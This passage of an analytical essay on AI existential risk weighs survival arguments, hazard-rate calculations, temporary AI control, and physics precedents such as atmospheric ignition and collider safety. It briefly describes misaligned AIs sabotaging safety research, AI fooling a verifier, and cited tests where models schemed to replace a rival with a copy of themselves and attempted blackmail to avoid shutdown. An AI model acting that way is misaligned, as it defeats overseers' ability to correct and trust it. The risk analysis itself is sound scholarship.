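None of these arguments needs an impossibility proof, but the limits these proofs establish could make failure more likely in several ways. One involves Yudkowsky's single critical attempt. A mathematical proof of safety would be especially valuable there because developers could obtain it without running the system and risking a disaster. No general procedure can supply safety proofs for every system, so developers have to build one they can verify or rely on what they learned from weaker AI.

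Impossibility results can also make safety more burdensome. A developer who insists on a sound verifier has to reject more systems or spend longer checking them than a less careful competitor. Carlsmith calls the extra burden of safety an "alignment tax", and a higher tax makes his alignment premise more likely to be true. A capable AI might also search for the rare programs that a fast checker gets wrong.

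How far a theorem should move the estimate depends on what people believed before. Suppose someone gives Carlsmith's alignment premise a probability of 20% if developers find an easy, general method of verification and 60% if they don't, and considers the two cases equally likely. The average is Carlsmith's 40%. A proof that no such method exists would raise it to 60%, and the total risk from 5.1% to 7.7%. But someone who never expected such a method would already have been at 60%, so the proof should not change their estimate. Turing published his theorem in 1936, so people who forecast AI risk have had time to take it into account.

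A widely known proof could reduce the risk by making developers less willing to deploy systems they can't verify. A theorem would make Carlsmith's estimate of the probability of catastrophe much higher only if it applied to the systems that developers build. It might show, for example, that any AI trained by current methods to outperform the best human strategists will seek power on the kinds of input it meets in ordinary use. Neither the halting-problem proof nor Rice's theorem shows anything close to this.

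## "AI Survival Stories": small risks added up over thousands of years

Carlsmith's six premises concern the years up to 2070. Over a longer period, much smaller risks can add up to just as much danger. In *AI Survival Stories* (2025), Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne argue that people are unlikely to keep control of powerful, misaligned AI for a few thousand years. They start by asking for a low risk, not certainty, but over such a long period the risk has to be so low that their standard comes close to a perfect guarantee.

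They list four "survival stories", ways in which humanity might avoid destruction by AI:

- Technical plateau: scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would make it extremely powerful.
- Alignment: extremely powerful AI exists, but destroying humanity would not serve its goals.
- Oversight: extremely powerful AI exists and some of it is misaligned, but people reliably detect and disable the dangerous systems.

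"Destruction" here includes extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. An AI government that left people free in their personal lives would not count.

Each story has its own difficulties. Millions of AIs no smarter than humans could threaten humanity if they ran much of the economy and the military, so a technical plateau would have to come early. A ban would have to last for thousands of years, although every country could gain by breaking it. Powerful AI might compete with people for resources or resist their control. Even if an AI left for space and harmed no one, the danger would remain, because companies would build another one that they could use.

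### From "sufficiently low" risk to "perfect" safety

Oversight is the story closest to the debate about impossibility proofs, since it relies on people to control AI that would otherwise destroy them. Cappelen and colleagues first define it as technology that keeps the risk "sufficiently low" for humanity to survive for many thousands of years. This definition describes sufficient control, and gives a rough period but no probability. They then describe "perfectly safe oversight", in which people can always tell when an AI is planning their destruction and can stop it. Later they call the necessary standard "near-perfect" and "extremely high", and they end by arguing that stable "perfect safety" is out of reach.

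"AI Survival Stories" gives three main reasons for pessimism. The first, "bottlenecking", is that safety measures depend on fallible people and devices. A human supervisor can miss an attack, and a shutdown switch can fail. The second, the "perfection barrier", is that long survival requires extreme reliability, while AI keeps getting more powerful and old safeguards may not work on new systems. The third, "equilibrium fluctuation", arises even if people use AI to improve the safeguards. Safety may be ahead most of the time, but now and then a new capability will arrive before anyone has a defence against it, and given enough of these dangerous periods, one will end in disaster.

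Cappelen and colleagues add that success would encourage people to take more risks. Developers whose systems are perfectly safe will want to make them more powerful, and may give up a little control for a lot more power.

A shutdown switch that can fail rules out perfect safety, but it might still keep the risk sufficiently low. Aiming for sufficiently low risk instead of perfect safety would matter little if the acceptable risk were indistinguishable from zero. Cappelen and colleagues don't calculate the acceptable risk, but the calculation is short.

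### What a constant risk adds up to

The hazard rate is the probability of catastrophe in a given period, provided none has happened before. If it is *h* every year, the chance of surviving *n* years is (1 − *h*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

| Risk per year | Chance of surviving 100 years | 1,000 years | 5,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | practically zero |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.7% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 61% |
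| 1 in 47,000 | 99.8% | 98% | 90% |

A risk of 0.1% a year leaves only a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 years. For a 90% chance of surviving 5,000 years, the total risk worldwide must be no more than about 1 in 47,000 a year. If 1,000 AI systems could each independently cause the catastrophe, the limit for each would be about 1 in 47 million a year.

This is a strict standard, but fallible safeguards could meet it. Suppose a misaligned AI makes a serious attempt to destroy humanity once every 50 years on average, and the safeguards fail to stop one attempt in 1,000. The risk is then 1 in 50,000 a year. This assumes the AI doesn't time its attempts. An AI that waits until the safeguards are down will succeed much more often.

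Fluctuations in risk can use up the allowance quickly. If the risk is 1% in one year of each century and zero in the rest, humanity goes through 50 dangerous years in 5,000. The chance of surviving all of them is 0.99<sup>50</sup>, or 60.5%. For a 90% chance, the risk in each dangerous year could be no more than about 0.2%.

### Risks that fall

Small risks add up like this if they stay the same, but they might fall. The philosopher Toby Ord calls a state in which the risk of existential catastrophe is low and stays low "existential security". *What is existential security* quotes his argument in *The Precipice* that this doesn't require zero risk, which he considers impossible. At a constant 1% risk per century, humanity would last 100 centuries on average. But if the risk fell by a tenth each century (1%, 0.9%, 0.81% and so on), the chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe would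 be about 90.5%.

A faster fall helps more. If the risk is 1% in the first year and halves every year after that, the chance of surviving for ever is:

0.99 × 0.995 × 0.9975 × … ≈ 98%

In general, if every hazard is below one, the chance of surviving forever is greater than zero exactly when the sum of all the hazards, *h*<sub>1</sub> + *h*<sub>2</sub> + *h*<sub>3</sub> + …, is finite. The chance of catastrophe is never more than this sum, which is 2% in the halving example. Ord compares the sum to a budget that all future generations have to share.

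Even if the yearly risk approaches zero, the chance of surviving forever is zero if the risk falls too slowly. If the risk is 1/100 in the first year, 1/101 in the second, 1/102 in the third and so on, the sum is infinite. The chance of surviving *n* years is then 99/(99 + *n*), which is 50% after 99 years, 9% after 1,000 years, and approaches zero after that.

The result also depends on how the risks in different years are related. Suppose experts put this year's risk at 0.1%. If the risk is 0.1% every year, humanity has a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 years. But the experts may instead think there is a 90% chance that the safeguards work and the risk is always zero, and a 10% chance that they are flawed and the risk is 1% every year. This year's risk is again 0.1%, but the chance of surviving 1,000 years is 90%. Each year of survival is evidence that the safeguards work, so the hazard rate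 falls even though nobody has improved them.

Correlation between safeguards has the opposite effect, because one shared flaw can disable them all. This could happen with the diverse AI agents that Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues propose.

### Temporary control

If the risk can fall, control doesn't have to be nearly perfect from the start. People could accept a higher risk for a short time and use that time to make later systems safer. Carlsmith's *AI for AI safety* (2025) describes such a strategy.

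Carlsmith distinguishes two feedback loops. In the capability loop, AI speeds up the development of more capable AI. In the safety loop, safe AI helps people make the next generation safe, for example by doing alignment research, improving cybersecurity, forecasting risks or helping rivals agree to slow down. The safety loop has to outpace the capability loop or restrain it. In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, the next essay in the series, he warns of "a recipe for disaster" if AI accelerates capabilities while safety work still depends on "slow, scarce humans".

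The strategy relies on a "sweet spot" when AI systems can radically improve safety but can't yet disempower humanity, given the precautions in place. People would try to reach this stage, stay there as long as possible, get useful work out of the systems and do a great deal of safety research.

Suppose the sweet spot lasts ten years with a risk of 1% a year, and the research then halves the risk every year. The chance of surviving the ten years is 90.4% and the chance of surviving all later years is 99%, so the chance of surviving both is just under 90%. If the research achieves nothing and the risk stays at 1% a year, the chance of surviving 1,000 years is about 1 in 23,000. So someone who accepts a 90% chance of survival could accept a risk during temporary control that is hundreds of times the long-run limit of 1 in 47,000 a year, but only if the risk falls afterwards.

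Carlsmith isn't sure people will get to use a sweet spot. AI systems capable enough to help might already be capable enough to take over, or progress might be so fast that the sweet spot lasts only briefly. He also lists three objections to the whole approach. People may be unable to judge whether an AI's safety research is good, misaligned AIs may sabotage that research while doing other work well, and AIs powerful enough to help may also be able to disempower humanity.

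Leaving the sweet spot is also dangerous, because AIs could then disempower humanity, and people would be relying on them to choose not to. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the safety research contains an unnoticed fatal mistake. In the ten-year example, this reduces the chance of survival from about 90% to 72%. Yudkowsky's worry about having only one critical attempt applies to this step.

Ord gives reasons to expect a lasting fall in risk. Better institutions and a better understanding of the dangers protect many later centuries, and there may be only a limited number of dangerous technologies to invent. Cappelen and colleagues would reply that developers will use any gain in safety to build something more powerful.

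But "AI Survival Stories" treats its four stories separately, which makes it easy to overlook combinations of them. Oversight might have to last only until people have worked out how to align AI or agreed on a ban that holds. The difficulty of overseeing misaligned AI for thousands of years is a much weaker objection to a plan that requires oversight for only ten years.

### Ellen's claim that control must last indefinitely

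Remmelt Ellen (2023), in *The Control Problem*, argues that short-term control is not enough. The post explains ideas of Ellen's mentor, Forrest Landry, and claims that nobody can soundly show that the long-term risk of extinction from AGI is below any reasonable percentage. If so, nobody could demonstrate even sufficient control, whereas the halting-problem proof rules out only a general method for perfect guarantees. "Long term" means infinite time in theory, but "decades to centuries" in practice.

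Ellen also makes a stronger claim, that AGI would be certain to cause human extinction eventually. The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. AGI, as Ellen defines it, is machinery that learns, maintains itself and produces its own replacement parts without any help from people.
2. To stay safe, it would have to detect and predict its effects on the world, compare them with some standard and correct them. Every step misses something, so it can control only a small part of its effects.
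3. Some of the uncontrolled effects help particular components to survive and multiply. Those components become more common, as in evolution.
4. The conditions that suit machines are different from those that people need. Chip production, for example, requires temperatures that would kill us. Over time, the machinery makes the Earth uninhabitable.

In terms of hazard rates, Ellen claims that the sum is always infinite. But the post contains no formal proof, and the second step doesn't show enough, because AGI would have to control only the effects that could kill people, not most of its effects. Ellen accepts that all control is incomplete and that the question is whether the amount of control possible exceeds the amount necessary, but the post doesn't measure or model either one.

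One commenter suggested using many redundant safeguards, so that harm would occur only if they all failed at once. Ellen replied that this works for aircraft software, because engineers know what they have to protect, but not for machinery that keeps changing in ways nobody foresaw. Error correction might make matters worse, by removing the harmful variants it can detect and leaving the others to spread. This is a good reason to think safety would take continual effort, but it doesn't show that the effort must fail.

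Another commenter wrote that, for now, people only need a solution good enough to help them find the next improvement. Ellen's argument doesn't rule this out during a sweet spot, as long as the AI systems still depend on people to build their chips and power stations. Such systems aren't AGI by Ellen's definition. The argument is against letting AI become self-sufficient afterwards.

### Chalk for a doomed climber

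Temporary control might also postpone a failure and make it worse. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk, which will help her climb higher but won't prevent the fall. It would be wrong to give it to her, because she would only fall from a greater height. They apply the same reasoning to AI:

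1. AI will certainly cause a disaster at some point, meaning an event that kills at least 10,000 people.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when this first happens, the worse we should expect the outcome to be.
3. Safety measures allow AI to become more powerful before the first disaster.
4. People shouldn't do something if they expect it to make things worse.

It follows that people shouldn't make AI safer. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne offer this as a puzzle, since the reasoning seems sound but the conclusion is highly implausible. They find the argument surprisingly hard to refute.

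The first premise is true if the risk of a disaster stays constant forever, but false if the risk falls fast enough. For example, if the risk is 1% in the first year and halves every year after that, there is a 98% chance that the disaster never happens.

That doesn't quite defeat the argument, because a 2% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 160 million expected deaths, far more than 10,000 deaths from an early accident. Someone might therefore prefer the accident if it reliably prevented the later catastrophe.

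Much depends on whether an early accident would stop people from building more powerful AI. *AI Survival Stories* includes a scenario in which a safety device saves a small city from an AI in 2030, no ban follows, and a stronger AI destroys humanity in 2040. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne recommend being ready to use accidents to win support for a ban, though they don't recommend causing any. The Hindenburg disaster ended the development of airships, but cars kill over a million people a year and remain legal. No reaction to an accident has held back a technology for a thousand years. If developers would respond to an accident by fixing the fault and building something more powerful, allowing the accident would achieve nothing.

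The doomed-climber example also works only for safety measures that resemble chalk. A climber who gains time can fasten a rope, and temporary control is meant to give people time to do the equivalent for AI. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne doubt that safety can improve fast enough, again because of bottlenecks, the perfection barrier and fluctuations. The argument therefore depends on whether the total risk can stay within a small budget.

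### The chance that all four stories fail

To estimate the chance of doom, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne multiply the probabilities that each of the four stories fails, given that the ones before it have failed. They calculate the result for several imaginary people, who give the stories these chances of success:

| | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Chance of doom |
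|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| "Alignment fan" | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| "Cultural plateau fan" | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

They consider the strong optimist's figures inappropriate and conclude that the chance of doom is significant, "say at least 5%". (One further example contains a slip. Somebody who gives each story a chance between 5% and 25% should put doom between about 32% and 81%, not 24% and 81%.)

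The argument about accumulating risk bears mainly on the figure for oversight, but Cappelen and colleagues note that it is also a problem for alignment. Readers choose both figures themselves. Even if a proof that people can't control misaligned AI for thousands of years convinced the moderate optimist that oversight is hopeless, the chance of doom would double to 12.5%, leaving an 87.5% chance of survival. Giving up on alignment too would double the chance of doom again, to 25%.

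Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, argues that someone with no information shouldn't give every survival story a 50% chance. One way to oversee AI is to use aligned AI, which fails if alignment fails. This dependence cuts the chance that oversight succeeds to 25% and raises the chance of doom from 6.25% to about 9.4%. Counting bans as another method of oversight raises it to 10.4%. A failed ban could also weaken oversight, because research might lose funding, leaving people with outdated methods when powerful AI arrives anyway. But an unknown fifth story with a 50% chance of success would halve the original 6.25%, and four such stories would reduce it to 0.39%. Grossi concludes that there is probably no sensible number, or even a range, that doesn't depend on assumptions about unknown stories.

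The journal Philosophy of AI published several other replies, including one by Vredenburgh that discusses precaution. Svarc's *Defending Alignment* objects only to the case against alignment. Svarc argues that nations' conflicting goals don't by themselves show that nations will destroy humanity. An AI may seek some power without seeking as much as possible, just as a father needs some power to look after his children but doesn't always benefit from more. Svarc also finds the evidence of dangerous goals weak. In one of the cited experiments, the failure was that a model asked an unnecessary question before doing a sum.

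Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne answered in December 2025 that they meant only to show that alignment is less likely, not to prove that it will fail. They point out that nations deter one another because their powers are comparable, which may not be true of people and superintelligence. They add that nations, too, may well cause an extinction-level catastrophe over thousands of years. They also cite newer evidence, including tests in which one model schemed to replace a competitor with a copy of itself and another tried blackmail to avoid shutdown. These examples make misalignment more credible, but they don't answer Svarc's question of how often it would lead to destruction.

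Dung argues that the method tends to overestimate the risk, because people may forget some ways to survive. For example, many superhuman AIs, none aligned or under human control, might stop one another from taking over. The survival method therefore gives an upper bound on the chance of doom. Arguments like Carlsmith's give a lower bound, because they may leave out some ways to die. Dung proposes using both. If the lower bound were above the upper bound, at least one of the estimates would be wrong.

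Cappelen and colleagues accept rival AIs as a fifth story, but they doubt it is clearly safer than a world with one dominant AI. Suppose half the AIs are aligned. If they all bargain peacefully, people might end up with about half the world's resources. If they fight, or if a few misaligned ones can easily destroy humanity, having aligned AIs as well may not help.

"AI Survival Stories" also accepts that its estimate is in principle an upper bound, but says it is probably close to the truth. It compares the estimate to predicting whether a friend will come to a party by listing the usual reasons for staying away, such as illness or a cancelled babysitter. That list is reliable because everyone knows many people who have missed parties. Nobody has seen a civilisation live alongside superintelligence for thousands of years, so there is much less reason to trust that a list of four or five survival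 stories is nearly complete.

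## The fear of igniting the atmosphere: how much certainty irreversible harm demands

Decades before AI developers did, physicists had to decide how small a chance of ending the world was acceptable. At a meeting in Berkeley in 1942, Edward Teller asked whether the heat of an atomic bomb might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. This fusion would heat the surrounding air and make more nitrogen fuse, until the reaction had spread around the planet.

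Robert Oppenheimer, who soon afterwards became director of the Los Alamos laboratory, travelled to discuss the danger with Arthur Compton, who led the project's work in Chicago. Meanwhile, Hans Bethe, the project's leading theorist, did a calculation and found the reaction "just incredibly unlikely", as he recalled in a 1991 interview printed in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. But nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) points out that physicists therefore could not call ignition impossible before they tested the first bomb, Trinity, in July 1945.

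### The 1946 calculation

Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the argument in a secret report in 1946, a year after the test. It compares two rates:

1. When two nitrogen nuclei fuse, they release up to 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV) of energy, which heats the nuclei around them.
2. The hot nuclei pass some of this energy to electrons, which give it off as X-rays. Air is transparent to these X-rays, so the energy escapes.
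3. The reaction can spread only if fusion produces energy faster than the X-rays carry it away.

Konopinski, Marvin and Teller deliberately exaggerated the danger wherever they lacked data. In one version of the calculation, they assumed that any two nitrogen nuclei that touched would react. The ratio of energy lost to energy gained, which they called the "safety factor", stayed above 1 at every temperature but fell to about 1.6 just above 10 MeV (more than 100 billion degrees).

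No bomb of the time could have produced the conditions for a safety factor as low as 1.6. To keep the reaction going, a bomb would have had to heat a ball of air more than 50 metres in radius to that temperature. This would have taken the complete fission of over a million kilograms of material, while the Trinity bomb contained about six kilograms of plutonium. Even then, the X-rays would have collided with electrons on their way out and carried off still more energy.

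The report's conclusion is nevertheless cautious. Its abstract, quoted in Discover's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, states that no self-propagating chain of reactions "is likely to be started". The last page mentions a "distant probability" that the air might burn in some more complicated way, and recommends further work because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

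Later work made the case against ignition much stronger. In the early 1950s physicists at Oak Ridge measured the fusion rates with an accelerator built for the purpose, and found them lower than the 1946 report had assumed. According to Wiescher and Langanke, the experimenters were not told why the measurements were needed. In 1979 two physicists at the Livermore laboratory calculated that igniting the oceans would take about 20 times as much deuterium (heavy hydrogen) as seawater contains, and a bomb of 20 million megatons. The largest bomb ever exploded had a yield of 50 megatons.

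### Compton's three in a million

The best-known number in the story comes from an interview with Compton that the novelist Pearl Buck reported in The American Weekly in 1959. As Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* retells it, Compton had decided that the project should go ahead only if the chance of igniting the air or sea was below three in a million. The calculated risk supposedly came out slightly lower.

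There are good reasons to doubt this. Horgan gives the figure as one in three million, which is nine times smaller. Bethe wrote in the 1970s that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton and that there had been "no chance whatever" of ignition. The physicist Adrian Kent asked Bethe about it in 2000, and Bethe replied through a colleague that Compton had made up the number "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large (Kent 2003, *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*). The 1946 report contains no probability and nothing from which one could be calculated.

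Kent still thinks Compton probably said it, since he never corrected an article that portrayed him as gambling with the future of humanity. If so, the number shows what risk one senior official considered just about acceptable in a war against Nazi Germany, but it is not evidence about the physics. With 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, a chance of three in a million amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths.

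Before the first underwater nuclear test in 1946, the physicist Percy Bridgman warned Bethe that the case for running "even the slightest risk of such a colossal catastrophe" would look very weak to an outsider. Bridgman admitted that he knew little nuclear physics. He mainly feared that the public would turn against science if it later learned that the safety argument had been flimsy.

### Killer strangelets

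The question came up again in 1999, when Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York was about to start a particle collider called RHIC. Some people feared that its collisions could create a "strangelet", a clump of hypothetical matter that would convert every nucleus it touched into more of itself until it consumed the Earth.

Physicists had strong theoretical reasons to think that dangerous strangelets do not exist, and they also had evidence that did not rely on theory alone. Cosmic rays have been causing collisions similar to RHIC's on the Moon for 4.5 billion years without destroying it. From this, one team derived upper limits on the risk over RHIC's ten-year life, ranging from 2 in 100 billion to 1 in 100,000 depending on the assumptions. Another team used the rate at which stars explode and arrived at 2 in 100 million.

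The second team called its limit "safe and stringent" and said RHIC could therefore safely run for 500 million years. Kent shows that this is a mistake. If the risk were 2 in 100 million per decade, the expected number of catastrophes over those 500 million years would be one, and the chance of at least one would be 63%. The first team initially described a limit of about 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". It withdrew the remark after Kent complained and relied on the theoretical arguments instead.

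Kent's main objection is that a risk can look tiny and still be too large. With six billion people alive, a 2 in 100 million chance of killing everyone means 120 expected deaths. Brookhaven would never have received permission for an experiment certain to kill 120 members of the public, and Kent argues that a small chance of killing everyone is at least as bad when the expected number of deaths is the same.

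He then works out what limit on extinction risk would be consistent with other policies. British rules on nuclear waste set a target of less than one in a million a year for the risk of an accident that might kill about five people. Killing everyone is about a billion times worse, so the limit should be about a billion times lower, or 10<sup>-15</sup> a year. If humanity could otherwise survive for another billion years at its present size, extinction would also prevent about 10<sup>17</sup> future lives, and counting those lowers the limit to 10<sup>-22</sup> a year.

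These figures are limits on acceptable risk, not estimates of the actual risk, which Kent says is zero if current theory is correct. The Moon's survival can only rule out risks so large that the Moon would probably have been destroyed, and even there it is weaker evidence than it seems. Kent points out that if the risk were exactly at the first team's limit, the Moon would still have had a 37% chance of surviving.

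Some people involved in policy at Brookhaven and CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, preferred an "asteroid test", under which an artificial risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risk of extinction by asteroid, about one in a billion a year. Kent finds this unconvincing because an industry that killed 10,000 people a year without their consent could not excuse itself by saying that many more die of natural causes.

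### The chance that the safety argument is wrong

CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which started in 2008, raised similar fears about strangelets and microscopic black holes. *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) concluded that there was no danger, because cosmic rays have produced more energetic collisions for billions of years without destroying the Earth, the Sun or denser stars. CERN published no probability, but according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), one of the reviewers mentioned odds below 10<sup>-40</sup> at a conference.

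How much confidence should anyone place in a number like that? Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, observe that a safety report gives the probability of catastrophe only on the assumption that its own argument is sound. The total risk also includes the chance that it is not:

P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe if sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe if flawed) × P(flawed)

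Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion. It looks careful, so we give it only a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a serious flaw, and if it does, we think there is a 1% chance of catastrophe. Then:

0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.00001

The total risk is about 1 in 100,000, which is 10,000 times the stated figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. Making the original calculation more precise would hardly help. Even if the report had given a risk of 10<sup>-40</sup>, or zero, the total would still be about 1 in 100,000.

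A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals, and many flawed papers never get retracted. They distinguish three places where an argument can go wrong:

- The calculation. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.
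- The model. A nuclear test in 1954, Castle Bravo, was about two to four times as powerful as its designers predicted, because they had left out the reactions of one form of lithium.
- The theory. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, before anyone knew that radioactivity was heating it.

RHIC's safety case had a flaw of this kind, which the experts missed. Five years after the collider started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. Humanity would see an intact Earth even if such disasters were common, so the Earth's survival is poor evidence that they are rare. After correcting for this, Tegmark and Bostrom still estimated the risk at below one in a trillion a year.

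No argument is certain to be sound, but Ord and colleagues point out that adding a second, independent argument makes it less likely that the whole safety case is flawed. If each of two arguments has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed and the flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million. The safety case for the LHC had several layers. Any black holes it produced should evaporate at once. If they didn't, they should keep an electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have produced charged black holes that destroyed the Earth if they were dangerous. If that argument also failed, the long survival of dense stars would still imply that such black holes grow very slowly.

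The formula doesn't rule out every action that can't be proven safe. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world, but there is no known way for it to do so, so not dropping it seems just as likely to cause a disaster, and the two risks cancel out. Ord and colleagues also apply the formula to their own reasoning. Even with a 90% chance that they are wrong and the report should be taken at face value, the remaining 10% would be enough to raise a one-in-a-billion estimate substantially.

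The hardest number to estimate is the chance of catastrophe if the safety argument is flawed. For colliders it may be extremely small, because a flaw in one argument would not create a strangelet. For a superintelligence it could be much larger. Cosmic rays have struck the Moon for billions of years without destroying it, but there is no similar natural evidence that superintelligence is safe, and Carlsmith and Yudkowsky have described how one could cause extinction.

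The formula applies to mathematical proofs too. Suppose a developer has a proof that a superintelligence will never cause a catastrophe. The specification may be incomplete, the model may leave something out, as the lift's model did, or the proof-checker may have bugs. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of such a flaw, and a superintelligence with a flawed proof has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the risk is 1 in 10,000. This is a thousand times lower than 10%, but it isn't a perfect guarantee about the world.

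### The case for near-certainty

People who demand an extremely low risk of extinction have several reasons, which don't all support the same limit.

Yudkowsky points out that nobody gets a second attempt. *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, Kent's companion paper, calls even a one-in-a-million chance of error "far from negligible" when the outcome could be global catastrophe. When harm is irreversible, it is worth doing far more checking, and worth waiting if waiting would reveal something useful.

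Another reason is the loss of future generations, and counting it makes Kent's limit ten million times stricter. He acknowledges that this is controversial, partly because it is hard to say who is harmed when people never come to exist. As a test, he suggests asking whether a disaster that killed everybody would be far worse than one that killed almost everybody and left the planet habitable. Anyone who says yes places a high value on the future, because the two disasters kill nearly the same number of people.

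Then there is consent. A mountaineer may accept a 1% chance of death for the sake of the climb, but the staff of a laboratory or an AI company would be accepting a risk on behalf of eight billion others. Kent complains that the limits for colliders depended on the personal attitudes of whichever physicists the laboratories happened to consult. Consent might require that people have some say in the decision, as well as a low risk. (A vote could also go the other way, and approve a risk that an ethicist would reject.)

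The precautionary principle seems to combine these concerns. Vredenburgh (2025), in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle*, states it roughly as a rule against choosing policies with "a suitable likelihood of a very serious harm". Vredenburgh argues that whether this rule supports banning dangerous AI depends on which decisions we consider together.

Suppose the principle forbids anything with more than a 1% risk of extinction, and developers release 50 increasingly powerful models, each of which adds a 0.1% risk. The principle permits each release by itself but forbids the series, because the total risk is 1 − 0.999<sup>50</sup>, or 4.9%. It doesn't specify whether to judge each release or the whole series. Vredenburgh expects politicians to think in the short term, as they have about climate change, and to judge each release separately.

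Cappelen and colleagues agree that this is a serious political problem, and add that a ban in Europe would achieve little if the United States and China carried on. But they think an ideal decision-maker could solve it in two ways. First, the decision-maker could count the effect of this year's release on later ones, since every year of development embeds AI more deeply in society and makes it harder to stop. Second, the accumulated risk will cross the threshold at some point, and the principle then requires a ban even if nobody can tell exactly when that happens.

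The reply works best if each release makes the next one more likely. If a government could stop at any time, an early release would add only its own 0.1% risk. The principle would then permit the first ten releases, which have a combined risk of about 1%, but not all 50. Either way, the principle as Vredenburgh states it applies above some threshold, so it doesn't require zero risk.

An obvious objection to all these arguments is that people could invoke a tiny chance of extinction to block almost any new technology. This problem is usually called "Pascal's mugging", after a thought experiment in which a stranger demands your wallet and promises an astronomically large reward in return. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that the objection is irrelevant to AI because the claimed probabilities of an AI disaster are "very far from tiny".

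### Limits that people have proposed for AI

The computer scientist Stuart Russell has suggested that the risk of extinction from AI should be no more than about one in 100 million a year. In 2025 Tegmark and three students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology proposed that companies calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that people lose control of a very powerful AI. Tegmark wants companies to give a percentage before they build one. He puts the probability at about 90%, which is 300,000 times the three in a million that Buck attributed to Compton.

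These proposals are separate from the thresholds in company policies and laws. The table compares Russell's number with the earlier ones, assuming a world population of eight billion.

| Proposed limit | Chance of catastrophe | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Compton, according to Buck (for one project) | 3 in a million | 24,000 |
| Russell (per year) | 1 in 100 million | 80 |
| Asteroid test (per year) | 1 in a billion | 8 |
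| Kent, from radiation rules (per year) | 10<sup>-15</sup> | 0.000008 |
| Kent, also counting future lives (per year) | 10<sup>-22</sup> | less than a trillionth |

These are all standards of sufficient control, since each allows some risk. But they differ by a factor of more than 10<sup>16</sup>, and the strictest may be impossible to demonstrate. If a developer's safety argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, then meeting Kent's standard of 10<sup>-15</sup> would require showing that such a flaw would lead to catastrophe less than once in a trillion times. A physicist might be able to show that for a collider, but it's hard to imagine what evidence could show it for a superintelligence.

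Russell's limit is also very demanding. If a flawed safety case had a 10% chance of leading to catastrophe, the chance of a flaw would have to be below one in ten million each year. No single proof is that trustworthy, so the developer would need several independent safeguards.

### What it costs to refuse

Kent accepts that a limit based only on harm could be too strict, because an experiment may also have benefits. RHIC, for example, might have contributed to a discovery that saves many lives. The possible benefits of superintelligence are much larger and may include protection against other catastrophes.

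Suppose that pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers carry a 0.1% risk of extinction each year, and that a superintelligence would end those dangers but has a 5% chance of causing extinction itself. Never building it would leave a 9.5% risk over a century, so building it now would be safer. But if 20 years of research could cut the 5% to 1%, waiting would be safer still, with a total risk of about 3%, including the 2% from other dangers during the wait. Never building the system and waiting for better safeguards therefore carry very different risks, although both mean not building it now.

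"The AI Dilemma", a 2024 paper by the economist Charles Jones, calculates how much extinction risk economic growth could justify. In its simplest model, AI makes people's consumption grow by 10% a year, but each year of use carries a 1% risk of extinction. Society can use AI for as many years as it likes and then stop, keeping the wealth it has gained. Jones assumes that a year of life is now worth about six times what a person consumes in a year.

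The best time to stop depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Let *c* be consumption as a multiple of today's. If a year of life is worth 6 + ln *c*, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount. After *T* years, *c* is e<sup>0.1*T*</sup>, so a year of life is worth 6 + 0.1*T*, and the chance of having survived is e<sup>−0.01*T*</sup>. That value multiplied by the chance of survival is highest at *T* = 40. People would then be about 55 times as rich, and would have accepted a 33% chance of extinction.

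If the value is 7 − 1/*c* instead, today's consumption is worth the same 6, but no amount of wealth can raise the value above 7. The same calculation can be done for this case and for one in which the value levels off even faster:

| Value of a year of life | Years of AI use | Consumption at the end | Extinction risk accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 + ln *c* | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 7 − 1/*c* | 4.5 | 1.6 times today's | 4.4% |
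| 6.5 − 1/(2*c*<sup>2</sup>) | 2.4 | 1.3 times today's | 2.4% |

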